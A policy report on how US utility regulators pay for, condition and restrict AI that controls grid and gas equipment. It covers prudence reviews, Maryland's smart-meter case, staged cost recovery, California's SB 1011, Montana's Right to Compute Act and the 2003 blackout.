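In a 2012 Pacific Power case, the Oregon Public Utility Commission required the company to show that its investments were prudent. Many commissions presume that a cost was prudent, and the utility has to defend it only if staff or an intervenor raises serious doubt. With AI, the evidence for that doubt would usually have to come from test records that the utility or its vendor holds.

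A prudence review has some influence over decisions made before it takes place, because it covers what a utility should have known. If a commission publishes the evidence it expects for closed-loop AI, a utility that deploys the AI without that evidence will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know. A well-publicised accident at another utility would have a similar effect.

But the review can come very late. Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE) asked to collect another $152.3 million for 2023, the last year of a three-year rate plan. In November 2024, the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Order Continuing the Year 3 Reconciliation Proceeding* (2024) found the company's evidence of prudence deficient. In December 2025, the commission allowed $77.2 million, according to its *Commission Substantially Reduces BGE Reconciliation Request in First MYP*.

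The "used and useful" test can even work against safety. A controller that runs in the background for a year, while engineers compare its choices with those of human operators, may not yet count as serving customers. The utility then has a reason to put it in control early. A commission could avoid this by counting the trial period as useful service, or by saying in advance that the controller is not in service until it passes certain tests.

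Advance approval comes at a better moment because the utility wants reassurance before it commits its shareholders' money, so the commission can ask for safety evidence in return. But commissioners who have approved a project may find it awkward to call it a mistake later.

Separate tracking accounts come in two forms. A rider, or tracker, is an extra charge that brings in money between rate cases. A deferral account only records costs, so that the commission can decide later whether customers should pay them. Both make a project visible and let the commission attach conditions, but with a deferral account the utility has to wait for the commission's decision before it can be paid.

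A commission can disallow only what the utility spent, a limit that matters a good deal for AI. If a $3 million AI system causes a blackout that costs customers $100 million, disallowing the system still takes only $3 million from shareholders.

Outage penalties can be larger, but they are a weak incentive to prevent rare failures. Suppose better monitoring costs $500,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious AI failure from 2% to 1%. A $10 million penalty makes that monitoring worth only $100,000 a year to shareholders. The penalty would have to be $50 million for the monitoring to pay for itself.

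Penalty formulas also often exclude major events, mainly so that utilities aren't penalized for hurricanes. Maryland's definition of a major event, quoted in the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Order No. 87591* (2016), covers any event in which more than 10% of a utility's customers in the state, or 100,000 if that is fewer, lose power and some wait over 24 hours to get it back. The definition doesn't mention the cause, so a formula with this exclusion could penalize a utility for a small AI failure but not for a very large one.

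A commission can also penalise bad management without waiting for an outage. In 2018 North Carolina's commission cut Duke Energy's rates by $70 million over its handling of coal ash. Utility Dive reported that the company had admitted system-wide shortcomings, which the commission thought had put customers at risk of inadequate or unreasonably expensive service. A commission might penalise careless supervision of AI in the same way, but it would first have to discover it.

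### Maryland's smart meters

BGE's plan to install more than 2 million smart electric meters and gas modules is the fullest example of conditional payment for new utility technology. The project would cost $835 million over 15 years, and the US Department of Energy had offered the company $200 million, most of it for the meters. BGE wanted to collect the rest through a surcharge, starting at 38 cents a month for electricity customers and another 44 cents for those who also used gas. It also wanted to require all customers to pay summer prices that varied with the time of day.

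Maryland's commission rejected the plan in June 2010. It objected that customers would take on significant financial and technological risks in exchange for savings that were "largely indirect, highly contingent and a long way off", as Power Magazine quoted the order. The Baltimore Sun's editorial *Dumb decision on smart meters* (2010) complained that the commission was too cautious and had put the federal grant at risk.

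BGE revised its offer in July. Richman (2010), in *BGE Across the Finish Line?*, reports that the company now asked to recover only 25% of the cost through a surcharge and would make time-varying prices optional for customers. On 13 August the commission approved the project but refused any surcharge. BGE could record its costs in a deferral account and ask for them in a later rate case, once it could prove that the system was worth more to customers than it cost. BGE accepted the terms on the morning of 16 August, reportedly the day of the federal deadline.

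The commission explained that if customers paid through a tracker and the project went wrong, it would have to consider ordering BGE to give them credits. BGE argued that waiting would hurt its cash flow and credit standing. According to *Maryland Regulators Get Their Way On BG&E Smart Grid Plan*, an August 2010 article, the commission found no concrete evidence for this. The commission promised not to quibble over small costs in hindsight, but would not declare any cost prudent in advance.

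The Maryland Public Service Commission's *2010 Annual Report* also lists as conditions a customer education plan with a $66 million budget and a set of measures covering installation, performance, benefits and spending. The commission was stricter with a neighbouring utility, Delmarva. Delmarva had not won a federal grant, so the commission put off its decision until the company could show that its meters would be cost-effective.

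BGE installed its meters between April 2012 and September 2015 and then asked for $140.7 million a year. In its 2016 order, the commission found that customers would get $1.28 in benefits for every dollar spent, after discounting future amounts. BGE had claimed $2.30 without discounting. The commission cut the request by $47.8 million. It disallowed $16.6 million that BGE had spent dealing with customers who refused a meter or did not reply, because the company should have expected such customers from the experience of other states. It also let BGE recover the remaining cost of its old meters, but without a return.

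So the conditions gave customers several years of performance data and a review that could disallow costs, but they did not give the commission a safety test before installation. By the time it judged the results, the meters were already on people's houses. Chang, a consultant to the state's consumer advocate, testified that the meters were failing at twice the rate BGE had expected. His analysis also found that the project was not cost-effective, and he urged the commission to disallow $193 million.

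Waiting mainly delayed BGE's cash, because the company added a return to the deferral account in the meantime. By 2015 the unrecovered investment had reached $345 million, so refusing the whole amount would have been much harder in 2016 than in 2010. The commission was worried about a sudden jump in bills and made BGE spread the deferred costs over ten years instead of five.

People also disagreed about whether BGE had passed. According to the majority, the consumer advocate's preferred methods gave between 94 cents and $1.14 of benefits per dollar, and two of the five commissioners dissented in part. An AI safety test could easily lead to the same kind of dispute. A commission that makes payment depend on an "acceptable" error rate should decide what that rate is and how to measure it before the utility starts spending.

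### How commissions have treated advanced software

Advocates of AI on the grid complain that commissions keep rejecting it. Colman (2026), in *AI could make power grid more efficient*, mentions 2018 refusals in North Carolina and Hawaii, and the Illinois decision on cloud software. The decisions surrounding both 2018 refusals were more favorable to software than this account suggests.

In North Carolina, Duke proposed nearly $8 billion of grid work, then cut it to $2.5 billion in a settlement. The settlement included software to optimise voltage, according to EDF's *North Carolina Utility Commission Rejects State's Grid Overhaul* (2018), a statement from an environmental group that regretted the commission's rejection of the plan. Duke wanted to pay for the work through a rider, but the commission said it had not shown the "exceptional circumstances" that would justify one. The commission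 also worried that a rider would give Duke unprecedented control over how much it spent and when, according to pv magazine's *NC regulators reject Duke's grid investment proposal, limit fixed charge increase* (2018).

NC WARN, a campaign group, notes that the commission considered much of the work routine and told Duke to raise payment in other proceedings, so the decision was mainly about how Duke would be paid. Critics had also pointed out that none of the measures had been through a cost-benefit analysis. The reported reasons do not include the safety of the voltage software.

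Colman reports that Hawaii's commission would not let Hawaiian Electric charge customers for software to connect microgrids, but he does not identify the order. Two other orders from early 2018 favoured the company. In January, the Hawaii Public Utilities Commission's *Decision and Order No. 35238* (2018) approved programmes that pay customers to let the utility adjust equipment such as water heaters and air conditioners, some of it in response to automatic signals. In February, the commission's *Decision and Order No. 35268* (2018) required the company to carry out a grid strategy with an estimated initial cost of $205 million.

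Hawaii's commission had dismissed an earlier smart grid application in January 2017, leaving the company free to apply again. It doubted that the project was cost-effective and thought that new technology might soon make it redundant or obsolete. When the commission backed the new strategy a year later, it said that future applications must demonstrate measures for computer security and privacy, customer benefits, and efforts to avoid stranded costs. Of all these decisions, this comes closest to demanding safety evidence before payment, although protecting a controller from hackers doesn't ensure that it will operate safely.

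The Hawaii commission has also set financial conditions on software. In 2016 it approved a new business management system for Hawaiian Electric, but capped recovery at $77.6 million and required at least $244 million of benefits for customers over 12 years. It also limited the return on money spent during construction to 1.75%. *Electric utility segment*, a note in the company's 2018 accounts, puts the final cost at $77.5 million. The company must report on the savings twice a year. A commission could set conditions on error rates or manual operation in a similar way.

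Cost is also the issue in California, where Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) wants to spend $45 million on round-the-clock monitoring for outages and wildfires. The programme draws on 5.5 million meters, 600 infrared cameras and 1,600 weather stations that use AI to forecast fire risk. Colman reports that state regulators are resisting because they want to keep bills down. PG&E's Andrew Abranches told him that without the funding the company would deploy the technology more slowly. A delay could be dangerous, because the system is meant to find fires early.

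In February 2026 Michigan's commission disallowed $63.7 million that DTE Electric requested for projects that lacked enough detail for a full evaluation. T&D World's *Michigan PUC Approves Additional $242.4 Million for DTE Electric Investments* (2026) does not describe any of these projects as AI. The decision is still a useful precedent because a commission could treat a missing safety case as missing detail. The Michigan commission also used an independent audit of the company's equipment and operations to decide which other investments to approve, including $200 million for utility poles.

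The commissions decided each of these cases on cost, missing information or the method of payment. None of them released money for AI on condition that it passed a safety test. Another commission may have imposed such a condition without attracting attention, since these orders can run to hundreds of pages and a condition on one software project might fill a single paragraph.

### Paying in stages

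Suppose the hypothetical electric company from the earlier sections wants to spend $30 million on AI that controls voltage on its local lines. Its commission could release the money as follows:

- $12 million enters the rate base at the start, when the system has passed tests on past data and begins to advise operators.
- $9 million follows after one year, if the advice has stayed within an agreed error limit and staff have shown in a drill that they can run the lines without it.
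- The last $9 million follows after two years, if the AI has controlled a small area safely and an outside auditor has checked the records.

The company writes off each part over ten years from its release. As before, it earns a return of 7% and its capital costs 6%, and the example ignores tax and discounting. In the first year it earns $840,000, compared with $2.1 million if the whole system had entered the rate base at once. The difference is 1.8% of its total return of $70 million. By the third year it earns slightly more than under ordinary treatment, because it has written off less of the investment.

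Shareholders care about the gain above the cost of capital over the life of the system, which is $1.65 million under ordinary treatment. The table shows the gain or loss under the staged order, assuming the system passes the earlier tests. In the last column, the company also collects 6% a year for the time it waited, but only on money tied to tests the system passes.

| Result of the last test | Nothing for waiting | 6% for waiting |
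|---|---|---|
| Pass | Gains $0.03 million | Gains $1.65 million |
| Fail, and recover the last $9 million without a return | Loses $3.4 million | Loses $2.9 million |
| Fail, and lose the last $9 million | Loses $9.5 million | Loses $8.9 million |

If the commission pays nothing for waiting, the company has almost no reason to start the project. If it pays 6% but disallows the last $9 million after a failure, the company needs to be about 84% sure of passing before the project is worthwhile. If the company can recover that money without a return, as Maryland allowed for BGE's old meters, it needs to be only about 64% sure. A company with $9 million at stake would also have a strong reason to argue for an easy test or a friendly auditor, so a smaller loss might produce more honest results.

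Parts of this design already exist. In Hawaii, the utility can collect money for approved projects that enter service between rate cases (Hawaiian Electric, 2019). For one power plant, the commission allowed the utility to collect up to 90% of the capped cost this way and left anything above that to the next rate case. In Maryland, an electric cooperative proposed testing 1,000 smart meters and reporting the results to the commission before installing 10,000. A utility could extend closed-loop AI from one neighbourhood to the next in the same way.

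The order would have to state clearly which promises are binding. The Oregon Public Utility Commission approved a charge for Portland General Electric's smart meters and a set of agreed conditions. In a later rate case, the parties disagreed over whether the savings estimates from the earlier proceeding still bound the company. They settled with a $1.7 million cut in the company's costs.

A staged order also controls only payment. If the company expected closed-loop control to save it a lot of money, it could switch the system on early and give up the last payment, unless the commission had direct power over its operations.

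### How much a commission may refuse

The US Constitution bars states from taking property without just compensation, so a commission cannot set rates so low that they are confiscatory. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Supreme Court held that a utility's return should be enough to keep it financially sound and able to attract capital. It also held that courts should review the overall effect of a rate order rather than each part of it.

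The Court applied this to a refusal of cost recovery in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989). Duquesne had spent about $35 million on nuclear plants that it later cancelled. Pennsylvania's commission agreed that the spending was prudent, but state law did not let the company charge customers for plants that had never served them. The Court upheld the law because the company's overall return was still adequate. A state may therefore apply a strict used-and-useful test even to prudent spending.

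A commission would rarely come near the constitutional limit with AI. If the hypothetical company lost the whole $30 million, its rate base would shrink by 3% and its yearly return would fall from $70 million to $67.9 million. A company already close to bankruptcy might have a better case. The Court warned in *Duquesne* that a state could face serious constitutional problems if it switched between methods so that investors paid for bad investments but did not benefit from good ones. This is another reason to announce safety conditions before the utility spends the money. State courts can also overturn an order that has no evidence behind it, so a commission that refused recovery simply because it distrusted AI would probably lose on that ground first.

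### Useful tools and cheap ones

Kim Getgen, whose organisation InnovationForce connects technology companies with utilities, told Colman that regulators routinely refuse to let utilities charge customers for new grid software. Dave Sheehan of the software company Uplight said regulators' reluctance had constrained some of the company's deals. Both have an interest in more utility spending, but the worked example supports their general point that a utility with little to gain from success and a lot to lose from failure will often decide not to try.

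Regulatory scrutiny can also increase demand for AI. Mishal Thadani, whose company Rhizome Data sells AI climate modelling, said most of its new business came from utilities responding to "much more diligent" regulators. Those utilities were buying AI to help justify their other investments.

Conditions on payment also work only when a commission can identify what the utility spends on AI. A $300,000 subscription would be less than 0.2% of the hypothetical company's operating expenses, and it might be part of a general software budget that nobody questions. Settlements make such spending even harder to identify. BGE's 2014 rate case ended in a black box settlement, in which the parties agree on a total without agreeing on, or disclosing, what goes into it. A vendor might also add AI to a control system that the utility already owns, at no extra charge. The commission would then have no cost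 to disallow, even if the new feature could open and close valves by itself.

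## Can a commission ban AI or require approval before use?

A commission can order a utility to switch off an AI feature even when there is no cost to disallow, because commissions regulate service and safety as well as prices. No commission appears to have banned an AI system this way yet, or required utilities to get approval before running one. Legislators in California and Montana have considered the subject, with very different results.

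### Powers over service and safety

California's Public Utilities Code shows how broad these powers can be. Section 451 requires every utility to provide the service, equipment and facilities needed for the health, safety and comfort of customers, employees and the public. Under Section 761, if the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) finds after a hearing that a utility's equipment, practices or methods of supply are unsafe, improper or inadequate, it must set new rules for them, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026), a briefing for state senators. The still broader Section 701 lets the CPUC supervise every utility in the state and do all things "necessary and convenient" to that end, according to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1168*.

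None of these sections mentions AI, but a pressure controller is equipment whether or not it learned its behaviour from data, and letting it run unsupervised is a practice. If a gas company let a model adjust the pressure in its pipelines, the CPUC could hold a hearing, take evidence on the model's errors, and order the company to test it again, have a person approve each change, or stop using it. The order would cover what the company does rather than what it spends, so it would apply equally to a free software update and a $20 million purchase. GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) notes that violating a CPUC order is a crime.

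A commission will find it harder to act before anything has gone wrong, because Section 761 depends on a finding about what utilities already do, and there is little evidence about a controller that has not run yet. The commission could get around this with a general rule. It would hold one hearing, find that running closed-loop AI without prior testing is itself an unsafe practice, and require every utility to file test results before running such a system.

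The CPUC has general orders on the safe installation and operation of electric and gas equipment, but it has not adopted safety requirements specific to AI. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses also found it unclear whether the CPUC knows which models all its utilities use. Utilities must report deaths, major damage and possible wildfire ignitions within two hours, or four outside working hours, but these reports come after the harm has happened.

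### Regulating a company without running it

Utilities have long argued against orders like these by saying that regulators may set rules for a company but may not manage it. In *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Chicago Great Western Railway* (1908), the Supreme Court let railways charge more to carry live animals than packed meat, which federal regulators had tried to stop. The Court wrote that railways were private property and that, although the public could demand good and equal service, "in no proper sense is the public a general manager".

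The leading case on utilities is *Missouri ex rel. Southwestern Bell Telephone Co. v. Public Service Commission* (1923). When setting rates, Missouri's commission had excluded more than half of what the telephone company paid its parent, AT&T, for equipment rental and services. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the rate order, partly because nothing suggested that the company had acted in bad faith. It held that a commission could not replace the directors' judgment with its own unless the directors had abused their discretion.

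Read strictly, this would leave little room for prudence reviews, which routinely question managers' judgment. Courts now let commissions do much more. In *Pacific Telephone & Telegraph v. Public Utilities Commission* (1950), California's supreme court still held that the commission could refuse to pass unreasonable charges on to customers but could not rewrite the company's contract with AT&T. By 1983, in *General Telephone v. Public Utilities Commission*, the same court let the commission require a telephone company to seek competitive bids for its switching equipment.

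Courts give regulators the most freedom on safety. In *Atlantic Coast Line Railroad v. Georgia* (1914), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring locomotives to carry electric headlights of a certain power, although the railway thought its oil lamps were good enough. In *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad* (1968), it upheld Arkansas laws setting minimum sizes for train crews. The railways argued that diesel engines left firemen with nothing useful to do, and the trial court agreed that the extra crew had no substantial effect on safety. The Supreme Court held that weighing safety against cost was the legislature's job. A state that wanted utilities to keep enough staff to run a plant by hand could rely on this case.

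Those were laws, and a commission has only the powers that a legislature or a state constitution gives it. But California's supreme court has read the CPUC's safety powers generously. In *San Diego Gas & Electric v. Superior Court* (1996), a family had sued over electromagnetic fields from power lines near their home. The CPUC had already concluded that the science did not establish a health hazard, but had still told utilities to take low-cost steps to reduce exposure from new lines. The court held that this was within the CPUC's authority and that the lawsuit would interfere with that authority. A commission with similar powers could probably require inexpensive precautions for AI before anyone proved it dangerous.

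A commission would therefore have strong legal grounds to order that no model may open a gas valve until it passes a given test. A utility would have a much stronger argument that the commission was intruding on management's decisions if the commission told it which vendor to hire or how to train its model.

### California's SB 1011

In February 2026 Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1011 to make the CPUC use its powers on AI. Several unions sponsored the bill. The first version was very strict and covered "automated decision systems", meaning any computation that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment in ways that materially affect people.

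A utility would have had to file a safety plan before using a high-risk system. It would then have run the system in a staging mode for 18 months, or another period the regulator chose, while people checked and approved every change. After that, a person would still have had to approve each output, and a licensed engineer would have had to approve engineering decisions. A high-risk system could never have acted by itself, which would have amounted to a ban on closed-loop AI in the most important parts of the grid.

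The bill would also have banned a lot of ordinary equipment. According to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026), the definition of a high-risk system covered automatic reclosers, which cut the power when they detect a fault on a line and restore it if the fault clears. It also covered valves that shut off gas during an earthquake, and the supervisory control systems that utilities use to monitor voltage and trade power in real time. Many of these contain no AI. A valve waiting for someone's approval could let a leak continue. The bill also did not make clear whether existing equipment would have to go through the 18-month trial.

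The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems at publicly owned utilities. The committee's staff pointed out that the bill's 24-hour deadline for reporting accidents was looser than the CPUC's existing rules.

McNerney agreed to a rewrite in April. Under the new approach, the CPUC would write the standards itself by 1 January 2028. The last version, dated 18 May, deals with these subjects:

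- Electricity and gas companies would have to disclose what types of AI model they use and how they use them. Water companies are not covered.
- The CPUC would set requirements for human review and approval, including the point at which a person must step in. It would also have to identify uses that are high risk, safety sensitive or likely to have a material effect on operations, and set review requirements for them.
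- Companies would have to identify the jobs that a planned AI system affects and their efforts to train and keep those workers. They could not let AI displace employees whom they need for safe, affordable and reliable service.
- Each company would file a plan to show that it complies, after consulting the unions affected. The CPUC could ask for records to check the plan, and the state's wildfire safety office could review AI that companies use to prevent fires.
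- The CPUC could prohibit a model if it found that deploying it would harm safe, affordable and reliable service.
- Publicly owned electric utilities, and the local bodies that buy power on behalf of residents, would adopt their own AI policies, consistent with the CPUC's standards.

The bill also directed the CPUC to identify steps to ensure that AI models "do not impact utility safety, affordability, and reliability". McNerney clearly meant harmful impacts, although the wording also covers improvements.

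Section 761 already lets the CPUC stop unsafe practices, so the power to prohibit a model would have added less than it seems to. It would still have let the CPUC act on what deploying a model "would" do, without a finding about current practice, and consider affordability as well as safety. The bill's deadline and duty to disclose would have added more, because a commission can't prohibit a model it doesn't know about.

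The bill did not require the CPUC to approve a company's plan before the company started using its AI. It also did not require a safety case or an outside audit, but the CPUC could have added either to the standards because the bill set only their minimum contents.

The April version required human reviewers to have relevant expertise, enough information and time to evaluate the output, and the authority to reject it without penalty. It also barred workloads and performance targets that made rejection impractical. An operator who has to review 300 recommendations in an hour has 12 seconds for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. The Senate's appropriations committee removed these conditions on 14 May. It kept a requirement for enough staff to make the review "meaningful", but left the CPUC to decide what that meant.

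The committee wanted to save money and give the CPUC more flexibility. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1011* (2026), the CPUC had estimated that writing and enforcing the standards would cost about $1.4 million a year. With the May amendments, the committee lowered the estimate to the high hundreds of thousands of dollars. Utility customers would have paid in either case. If PG&E's customers alone had paid the full $1.4 million, it would have cost them about 25 cents a year for each of the utility's 5.5 million meters. Neither estimate includes what the utilities would have spent on extra staff and paperwork.

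### The arguments over the bill

The California Federation of Labor Unions explained its support in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026). Utilities currently use AI to save staff hours of searching documents, and the federation feared that they would extend it to running the system without proper controls. A small error in a map or an equipment record could then lead a utility to miss a gas leak or fail to prevent a wildfire. The federation also worried that AI would displace experienced engineers and field workers. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, but losing these workers is also a safety problem, because the utility may have nobody left who can tell when the model is wrong.

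The California Chamber of Commerce, several public power agencies, San Diego Gas & Electric and Southern California Gas opposed the bill. The two companies had opposed the first version unless McNerney amended it, and were still listed as opponents after the April rewrite. The Chamber argued that the new definition was still too broad and could cover "decades of standardized utility technology", such as outage management systems and power plant controls.

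The rewritten bill defined an AI model as a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that influence physical or virtual environments. The Chamber was probably right that this definition would catch some old software. Since the 1970s, grid operators have used software that estimates the voltage across a network from incomplete and noisy measurements, which is a kind of inference. A simple recloser arguably doesn't infer anything, because it follows a fixed rule for when the current is too high.

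The broad definition would be fairly easy to fix. Montana's law uses nearly the same definition but limits it to systems based on machine learning, which would leave out most of the older equipment. A broad definition also mattered less by May, because the bill no longer required 18 months of staging for every high-risk system. An old control program might only have needed a line in a disclosure. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses suggested that the CPUC might have to judge uses case by case, so that human review did not get in the way of AI that makes the grid safer.

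Opponents also doubted that the CPUC was equipped to regulate AI models. The Southern California Public Power Authority objected that the bill would extend the CPUC's power to utilities that answer to local voters. Every publicly owned electric utility would have needed a policy consistent with the CPUC's standards, even if it used no AI or already had a policy. Exempting utilities that use no AI would have met part of this objection, but better drafting would not have settled the disagreement about who should govern public utilities.

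SB 1011 passed three Senate committees, by votes of 13 to 3, 7 to 2 and 5 to 2, but the full Senate never voted on it. On 28 May McNerney had it moved to the inactive file, where bills stay until someone revives them. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) lists no later action, and the bill lapsed when the two-year legislative session ended on 30 November.

It was McNerney's second attempt, as DiFeliciantonio reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (2026). His earlier bill, SB 833, would have required state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure to have a person monitor the AI in real time and approve any action before the AI carried it out. It did not apply to investor-owned utilities, but it could have covered agencies such as the Department of Water Resources, which runs large pumps and hydropower plants. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to none in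 June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). The Assembly's appropriations committee postponed it in August 2025 and shelved it on 13 August 2026, as CalMatters' *SB 833* (2026) records. McNerney's SB 813, on independent organisations that verify AI, passed both houses that month.

### Arizona asks questions

Arizona's commission has so far only asked for information. On 24 March 2026 one of its members, Lea Márquez Peterson, opened docket AU-00000A-26-0060, a public file on the use of AI to deliver energy and water. She asked electricity and gas companies and the larger water companies how they used AI in their operations, including planning and forecasting, storm response and buying equipment (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2026). Priest's *Power play* reports that she also asked the largest utilities, in a letter, about their future plans.

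Márquez Peterson was at least as interested in encouraging AI as in controlling it. She told Priest that Arizona had mostly discussed data centres' use of electricity and water, while speakers at national conferences were also talking about how AI could make utilities more efficient. The docket's title likewise refers to AI delivering energy and water "more efficiently and reliably". A commission that starts from this position could still write safety rules, but it could also make it easier for utilities to recover the cost of AI.

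The commission held its promised workshop on 21 October, according to a press release that Targeted News Service carried. Published accounts of the docket do not describe what the utilities filed.

The Arizona commission's announcement of its AI inquiry only "requests" that utilities take part. EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), an opinion article from a vendor's point of view, overstates this by describing the commission as "directing" utilities to explain their AI. An inquiry lets a commission collect facts and opinions, and a utility that answers vaguely breaks no rule. To bind the utilities, the commission would have to propose a rule, take comments on it and vote to adopt it, or issue an order in a particular case. New York's commission ordered its utilities in September to file an inventory of their AI, though an order to disclose AI is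 different from a rule about when a utility may use it.

A rule might require, as the article suggests, that any action that changes the state of the grid trace back to a human decision "or a human-approved protocol", and that the utility keep a tamper-proof record of each step. The record would be valuable after an accident. But the exception for protocols would allow almost anything, because a utility could give one-time approval to a protocol that lets the AI operate switches at any time. A useful rule would have to limit what the protocol may allow, for example by specifying which switches the AI may operate and under what conditions.

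### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana has a law on AI that controls critical infrastructure. It requires very little, but the original bill came close to a full requirement for fallback capacity. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone who let AI control a critical facility to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have needed a fallback mechanism and a plan for operating without the AI, and would have had to test and review these arrangements every year.

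Legislators then removed all of it, including the shutdown requirement. Governor Greg Gianforte signed what was left on 16 April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) says that when a "critical" AI system controls all or part of a facility, the deployer "shall develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan the deployer has prepared under federal requirements also counts.

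So the policy comes after the AI is running, and the act sets no deadline for it. The deployer doesn't have to test the policy, file it or show it to anyone. The act doesn't name an agency to check the policy or set a penalty for not having one. It could have used the list of approvers in the state's law on wildfire plans. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), from that law, names an "approval authority" for each kind of utility: the commission for regulated companies, the trustees for a cooperative, and the city council or city commission for a municipal utility.

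The act's coverage of AI systems is also unclear. Critical facilities include power plants and substations, but an AI system is "critical" only if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. The act never defines "consequential decision". Laws on automated decisions elsewhere, such as Colorado's, use the term for decisions about people, like whether someone gets a job or a loan. A utility could argue that adjusting voltage is not such a decision. It could also rely on the act's exemption for systems that perform "a narrow procedural task".

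The rest of the act may restrain regulators more than this part restrains utilities. It requires any government action that restricts the lawful private use of computing, and so infringes on rights to property and free expression, to be "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Government action includes rules, conditions, tests and permits. If Montana's commission ordered a utility to test an AI controller before using it, the utility could challenge the order under this standard, which is much stricter than the one courts usually apply to safety regulation.

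The commission could reasonably reply that keeping the power on safely is a compelling interest by most people's standards. The bill as introduced expressly listed the ability to shut down AI and return a facility to human control as a compelling interest, but the final act lists only making sure that the facility "develops a risk management policy". The list is not exhaustive, so the commission could still argue for shutdown controls, though it would have had an easier case under the original wording.

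Other states have considered similar laws. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts legislation for states, promotes a model version. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* argues that the government should have to justify new restrictions, instead of citizens having to persuade officials that a technology is lawful. This is a sensible default for most uses of a computer, but it is less suited to a utility monopoly, whose customers can't switch if its AI is unreliable. New Hampshire's bill did not become law in 2026. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that a bill in Idaho failed in committee and that Ohio and South Dakota were considering others.

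The table compares these measures.

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds | Does it act before use? | Safety case, fallback capacity or audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 761 | In force | Utilities that the CPUC regulates | Only if the CPUC writes a general rule | The CPUC could require any of them, but has not done so for AI |
| SB 1011 as introduced | Rewritten in April 2026 | Electricity and gas utilities, private and public | Yes | Safety plan, 18-month trial and logs |
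| SB 1011 as last amended | Lapsed in November 2026 | Private electricity and gas companies; public electric utilities through their own policies | The CPUC could prohibit a model, but companies would not need approval | Compliance plan, staff for human review, records on request |
| SB 833 | Shelved in August 2026 | State agencies that run critical infrastructure | Yes, before each action | Human monitoring and approval |
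| Arizona docket | Workshop held in October 2026 | Nobody | No | None |
| Montana's bill as introduced | Weakened before passage | Anyone whose critical facility AI controls | It would apply once AI had control | Fallback capacity, with yearly review and testing |
| Montana's act | In force | The same, if the AI makes a "consequential decision" | No | Risk management policy only |

The two strongest proposals, a safety plan and fallback capacity, were dropped before their bills reached a final vote. California's first bill failed partly because it applied the same rules to an earthquake valve as to an experimental AI. Montana's original text had less of this problem because it applied only to machine learning and allowed a reasonable time for a return to human control.

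### Could federal law override a state rule?

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The order lists some kinds of state law that the federal government should not override. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) mentions child safety and data centre infrastructure, and the order also includes states' own purchase and use of AI. That last exception would have helped SB 833, which covered state agencies, but nothing on the list clearly protects a rule about the AI that private utilities use.

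An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, or a federal agency using powers that Congress has given it. But Tech Policy Press found that states had moved towards laws on child safety, data centres and consumer protection in 2026, and thought the prospect of a federal override had probably contributed to the shift.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), it would require AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks and have outside auditors check that they comply. These duties would not apply to a utility that connects a model to its switches unless the utility was also a developer. A federal law that replaced state rules with duties on developers could therefore leave a gap in the rules for utilities that use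 AI.

How much a federal override would affect commissions depends on its wording. A ban on state laws that regulate "AI models" could easily cover a measure like SB 1011, which regulates AI models by name. It would be harder to use against a section 761 order that required every new automatic pressure controller to pass the same test, whatever software it ran. A commission worried about an override therefore has a reason to write its rules about equipment and hazards and to mention AI as little as possible. It would need to exempt older devices with a good safety record, or repeat the mistake in the first version of SB 1011.

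Federal law limits what states can regulate. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants. California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant uses generative AI to search its files and prepare federal paperwork. The CPUC may ask what this AI costs customers, but it could not set nuclear safety rules for its use.

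States have more freedom on the high-voltage grid. The Federal Power Act lets them protect the safety and reliability of electric service within their borders, as long as their actions do not conflict with a NERC reliability standard. A commission could ask for tests of a substation's AI that NERC does not require, but it could not order the utility to operate the substation in a way that NERC's standards forbid.

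## What do grid reliability standards already demand of automation?

Companies on the high-voltage grid already need outside approval before they switch on some kinds of automatic control. This requirement comes from reliability standards, which became binding in the United States after a blackout in August 2003. One cause was a software failure that the control room didn't notice for more than an hour.

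### The 2003 blackout

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the blackout hit an area of about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. It cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, and power took four days to return in parts of the country.

The trouble started at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Nobody can watch thousands of readings at once, so its operators relied on software to sound an alarm when a line failed or a voltage went out of range. The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to neighbouring grid operators. If FirstEnergy's operators had known that the alarm program had failed, they could have checked their screens one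 by one. But the company had no system to alert them to the failure, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was running normally.

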